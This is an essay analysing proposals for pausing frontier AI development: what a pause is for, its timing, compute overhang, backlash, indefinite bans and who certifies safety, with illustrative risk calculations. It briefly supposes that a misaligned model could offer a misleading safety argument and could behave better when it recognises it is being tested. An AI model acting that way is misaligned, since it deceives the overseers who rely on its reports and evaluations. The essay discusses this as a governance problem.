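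Holden Karnofsky, who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote that researchers could already learn a huge amount from the best models of the day (Karnofsky, *We're Not Ready*, 2023). He also thought companies might need years to protect their models from theft. That work doesn't require a more capable model, so an earlier pause would have given them a head start.

Another answer is to have AI systems do the safety research. Carlsmith favours this because human alignment researchers are too scarce and too slow. Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, describe an experiment in which Anthropic's models proposed and tested ideas on an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97 per cent in five to seven days, while two human researchers improved it by 23 per cent in a similar time.

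That is an impressive result, but it was on a single problem where the researchers could measure progress. An argument that a superintelligence will stay honest is much harder to score, and a misaligned model could give a misleading one. AI systems that can do safety research can usually help with capabilities research too, so a pause that relied on them would need rules about what they may work on and a way to check compliance.

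Paul Christiano, who runs the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, also hopes that AI systems will solve alignment. Speaking for himself in Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gives no single current approach better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. He wants laboratories to pause improvements to their algorithms until they can protect their model weights and research secrets, because otherwise China might steal a superintelligence midway through its development, and the laboratories could no longer risk slowing down if it started to misbehave. This is a good answer to Patel's question because it gives the pause a purpose and a condition for ending it that outsiders could test, for example by hiring skilled hackers to attempt a theft.

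Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI propose a far longer halt. They doubt today's researchers can solve alignment in a few years, and hope people can first find ways to make humans more intelligent. Suppose this took 25 years and 0.75 per cent of people died each year. If a launch today had a 20 per cent risk, the smarter researchers would have to get it below 3.5 per cent to improve the odds for people now alive. If the risk today were 80 per cent, getting it below 76 per cent would be enough. The plan therefore makes sense mainly to people as pessimistic as Yudkowsky and Soares.

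Governments could also use a pause to negotiate with China, as Lifland proposes, or to prepare for more dangerous AI. Fist and Khan want governments to develop ways to verify agreements, strengthen defences against cyberattacks and pandemics, and learn more about how companies automate AI research. They propose starting now, without a pause, because these steps would do little harm if the danger turned out to be small.

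### Whether to pause early, late or in steps

What a pause is for affects when it should happen. Diplomacy, security and new laws need time more than better models, while alignment research needs both. The Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's experiment suggest that a month of alignment research is more productive with stronger models, but neither shows how much more. Lifland doubts that even AI-assisted research will produce a reliable method for aligning superintelligence within a year or two, so he would act now to gain time.

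Suppose that only one pause is politically possible, that it would last a year, and that the risk is 20 per cent. A year of safety work would cut the risk by 1 percentage point with today's models, or by 6 points with models close to the dangerous level. The late pause is better if the chance that people will stop at that point is more than one in six. If getting that close to the dangerous level adds 2 points of risk, the chance has to be more than one in two.

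These figures are only illustrative, but they show why people who agree about the value of stronger models can still disagree about timing. Patel's plan, like Plan C, depends on people stopping when AI is most valuable. Someone who doubts they would stop then has a reason to favor an early pause, even if it achieves less.

Under Karnofsky's ideal, a global pause would end once it was clear how to go a little further with negligible risk of catastrophe, and would resume before the next dangerous step. Nobody would have to choose a single moment for a pause. He thought this cycle might last for decades. Each advance would give safety researchers a slightly better model, but governments would have to agree repeatedly on how far to go.

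### How a badly designed pause could backfire

Karnofsky said in 2023 that if everyone shared his views, the world would pause immediately. He was less sure about campaigning for a pause, because he feared governments would adopt only a partial one. Researchers might move from countries that took part to countries that did not. A ban on large training runs might leave companies free to improve their algorithms and buy more chips. Weak rules might work like an honour system, with careless people racing ahead while careful ones stopped.

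He thought an American law limiting training runs would probably be good if it had broad public support, even without international enforcement at first. He thought an executive order would be bad if enforcement was patchy and the next president was likely to cancel it. He had low confidence in both judgements. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

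Karnofsky supported responsible scaling policies as a compromise, since people who disagreed about the danger could still agree on conditions for a pause. Three years later, companies have made some conditional pauses, but people still disagree about going further. Dan Hendrycks called for a pause on frontier training in November 2026, and Lifland also wants a pause, while Amodei still opposes a halt.

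### Overhang

During a pause in training, factories can keep making chips and researchers can keep improving algorithms. When the pause ends, developers can use the added chips and better algorithms all at once. Patel gave this build-up, known as an overhang, as a reason a global pause would be hard to sustain.

The table shows how large it could become if the world's AI compute grew tenfold every two years, as forecasters expected in 2025, and better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given result every eight months. The last column gives the product of the two gains.

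| Length of pause | Growth in hardware | Gain from better algorithms | Combined increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 1.7 times | 3 times |
| 1 year | 3.2 times | 2.8 times | 9 times |
| 2 years | 10 times | 8 times | 80 times |

A pause would not put developers further ahead when it ends, because they would have had the same resources by then without it. But they would skip the intermediate models, which might have revealed problems that were still small. Carlsmith also worries about releasing so much built-up progress into a society that has not had time to adapt to it.

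Governments could prevent most of this by raising the limit on training gradually. If they let the limit double every two months, an 80-fold increase would take about 13 months. They could also restrict chip production and research on algorithms during the pause, as Karnofsky's ideal version would. The table probably overstates the increase, because companies would buy fewer chips if they could not use them to train better models.

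Another objection to pausing is that too little progress would follow. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026), a LessWrong post, argues that AI's rapid progress depends on heavy investment. A pause would scare investors away, and they would be so hard to win back that superintelligence might never arrive. But if investors leave, there will be few new chips to create an overhang, and if they keep buying chips, restarting will be easy. Which happens probably depends on how long they expect the pause to last, so overhang is more of a problem when a pause has a known end, and lost investment is more of a problem when it doesn't.

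### Less careful developers

FLI told critics in 2023 that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. That reply is weaker now that the American lead over China is, by Amodei's estimate, only about 6 to 12 months. Sanders and Casar's pause could easily last longer than that. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act would allow 18 months before most of its measures took effect, and a new cabinet department might need at least as long to write its rules.

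One reply is to make the pause conditional on what others do, as Hassabis and Amodei suggested. This protects careful developers, but it may also mean that nobody pauses first. Lifland would have the United States pause first. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race to superintelligence, American companies would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing. This limits how far the United States could fall behind. But China would also know that it could end the American pause by refusing to negotiate, so the plan depends heavily on whether China wants the pause to continue.

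### Backlash

If a pause passes without a disaster, people may conclude that its supporters "cried wolf", in Karnofsky's phrase. He feared that development would then restart faster than before, with a more intense race between countries. Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a debate between the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil, includes the objection that if a pause happens now, people "still won't understand what's at stake".

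The 2023 letter is a small test of this fear. Its signatories warned of profound risks, no catastrophe followed, and Amodei still thinks they were wrong to ask for a pause then. Yet three years later, he and other heads of AI companies called for a slower pace. The letter did no economic damage, however, because nobody obeyed it. People might not forgive a mistaken pause that took away their jobs or savings.

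Fist and Khan also see a danger in waiting. If AI became much more dangerous before governments had prepared, frightened politicians might pass "ill-thought-out or even draconian policies". Their example is the proposed ban on AI data centres, which would slow AI research but also deprive the rest of the economy of computing power. Sanders had introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, a bill of this kind, in March (Sanders, 2026). Fist and Khan would rather identify the riskiest kinds of automated AI research, limit only those, and encourage companies to move staff and chips to safety work and useful products.

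Katja Grace disagrees with people who think campaigners should be afraid of stirring up an uncontrollable public. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (Grace, 2026), she argues that too much regulation would do very little harm compared with too little. That is true if a catastrophe is likely and close, but less clear if the risk is a few per cent and a clumsy law discredits the better one that should have followed.

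### A pause that becomes a permanent ban

In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), Matthew Barnett put the chance of an indefinite pause at 10 to 50 per cent. He used the term for legal restrictions that have no fixed end date and delay advanced AI by more than ten years. A different Barnett co-wrote MIRI's paper on halting AI.

Matthew Barnett describes three ways governments could halt advanced AI indefinitely. They could ban it outright, as many have banned human cloning. They could keep extending a temporary pause, as Germany did after 2011, when a three-month halt at some nuclear plants became part of a plan to close all the country's plants. Or they could leave AI legal but regulate it so strictly that nobody could build it. He thinks extension would be the natural outcome, because no one knows how to prove an AI system safe and governments would grow more afraid of the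 overhang the longer they waited.

Grace thinks the risk of never restarting is low. She compares the worry to that of someone on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. She argues that if AI is as valuable as its supporters say, people will not forget about it. This answers the fear that society would lose interest, but not Matthew Barnett's main point, which is that people could badly want AI and still be blocked by a law that required a proof nobody could supply.

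A long ban would also be difficult to maintain. Matthew Barnett estimated that about 10^24 operations, which cost only about $1 million in 2023, might eventually be enough to train a human-level AI. As training gets cheaper, governments would have to watch more and more people, and he thinks a ban lasting several decades would probably require a global police state. The entrepreneur Max Hodak similarly objected to Hendrycks's proposal, saying that a training ban would need "an exhaustive surveillance state" (Constantin, *DealBook AGI panel*, 2026).

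A pause law could reduce the risk of an accidental permanent ban by expiring unless legislators renewed it. They would have to defend each extension with current evidence. But an expiry date could end a pause that was still necessary, perhaps during an election campaign funded by AI companies. Supporters of a short pause should want an expiry date, while people who expect alignment to take decades have good reason to object.

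### Who decides that it is safe to continue

Before work resumes after a pause, someone has to approve the next stage as safe enough. Carlsmith would make it illegal for a company to proceed until a neutral third party certified that it had met clear safety standards. The company would have to make a safety case, which is a detailed argument backed by evidence, at least as thorough as those for nuclear power or commercial flight.

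The certifier needs power as well as independence. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to Amodei's comparison between evaluators inside AI companies and supervisors inside banks. Banks listen to their supervisors because the government can impose serious penalties, but evaluators whom a company admits voluntarily have no such penalties behind them.

There is even less agreement on the standard. FLI's 2023 letter called for systems to be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Karnofsky wanted catastrophic risk to be negligible, and Lifland wants high confidence. To apply any of these phrases, an examiner would have to decide how much risk it allows.

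A numerical limit on risk would make the standard clearer but not easy to meet. If a model passes n independent tests without a failure, examiners can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. They would need about 3,000 passes without a failure to show a rate below one in 1,000, and 3 million to show a rate below one in a million. Even then, the estimate would hold only if the tests resembled real use and the model did not behave better because it recognised that it was being tested. Examiners could not be sure of either condition for a model more capable than any before it.

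For this reason, Lifland thinks companies and regulators must for now make disputed judgements about which models to block. His proposed cap on compute for AI research would avoid these judgements, since officials can measure compute without judging whether a model is safe. However, someone would still have to decide when to raise the cap.

Greenlighting is even harder between rival states. Examiners may need to know how a developer trained its model, what the model can do and how its safeguards work in order to judge a safety case. That information could help a rival build a similar model or get past the safeguards. Even pure alignment methods can be sensitive, because a model that follows instructions more reliably is more useful to an army.

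Each country could certify its own models using shared tests, but the other would have little reason to trust the results. Examiners from neutral countries could work inside the laboratories and report only a yes or no. This would reveal less, but a government would have to rely for its safety on a verdict it couldn't check. Or the rivals could build the next model together, so that neither had secrets to protect. That would give a single organisation control of the most powerful AI. Carlsmith thinks this is a particular danger of international schemes that allow safety research and greenlighting.

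### Whether to wait for proof

In a poll quoted in the discussion of plex's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), 64 per cent of respondents said developers should wait for proof before building superhuman AI, and only 5 per cent supported the status quo of fast, unregulated development. But "proof" could mean anything from strong evidence to a mathematical guarantee.

Suppose that ordinary safety work has lowered the risk to R and can lower it no further, but that a complete proof of safety will arrive after t more years. Waiting improves the odds of a good outcome if

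t < −ln(1 − R) / m

where m is the background risk per year and ln is the natural logarithm. The table gives the longest wait that is worthwhile.

| Remaining risk from AI | Individual death rate of 0.75% a year | Non-AI existential risk of 0.1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30 years | 223 years |
| 5% | 7 years | 51 years |
| 2% | 2.7 years | 20 years |
| 0.5% | 8 months | 5 years |

Matthew Barnett doubted that anyone could meet a strict standard of proof within decades, and thought it might take centuries. If he is right, waiting for proof once the risk is down to 2 per cent makes little sense, even for someone who cares only about humanity's survival. Carlsmith also thinks supporters of restraint should accept that it could come to do more harm than good while a significant risk of misalignment remains.

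If the risk is 20 per cent, however, waiting a century for proof of safety would improve humanity's chance of survival. If safety research stalled with the risk at that level, the indefinite ban that Matthew Barnett fears would be better than going ahead, as long as governments could enforce it without creating a comparable danger.
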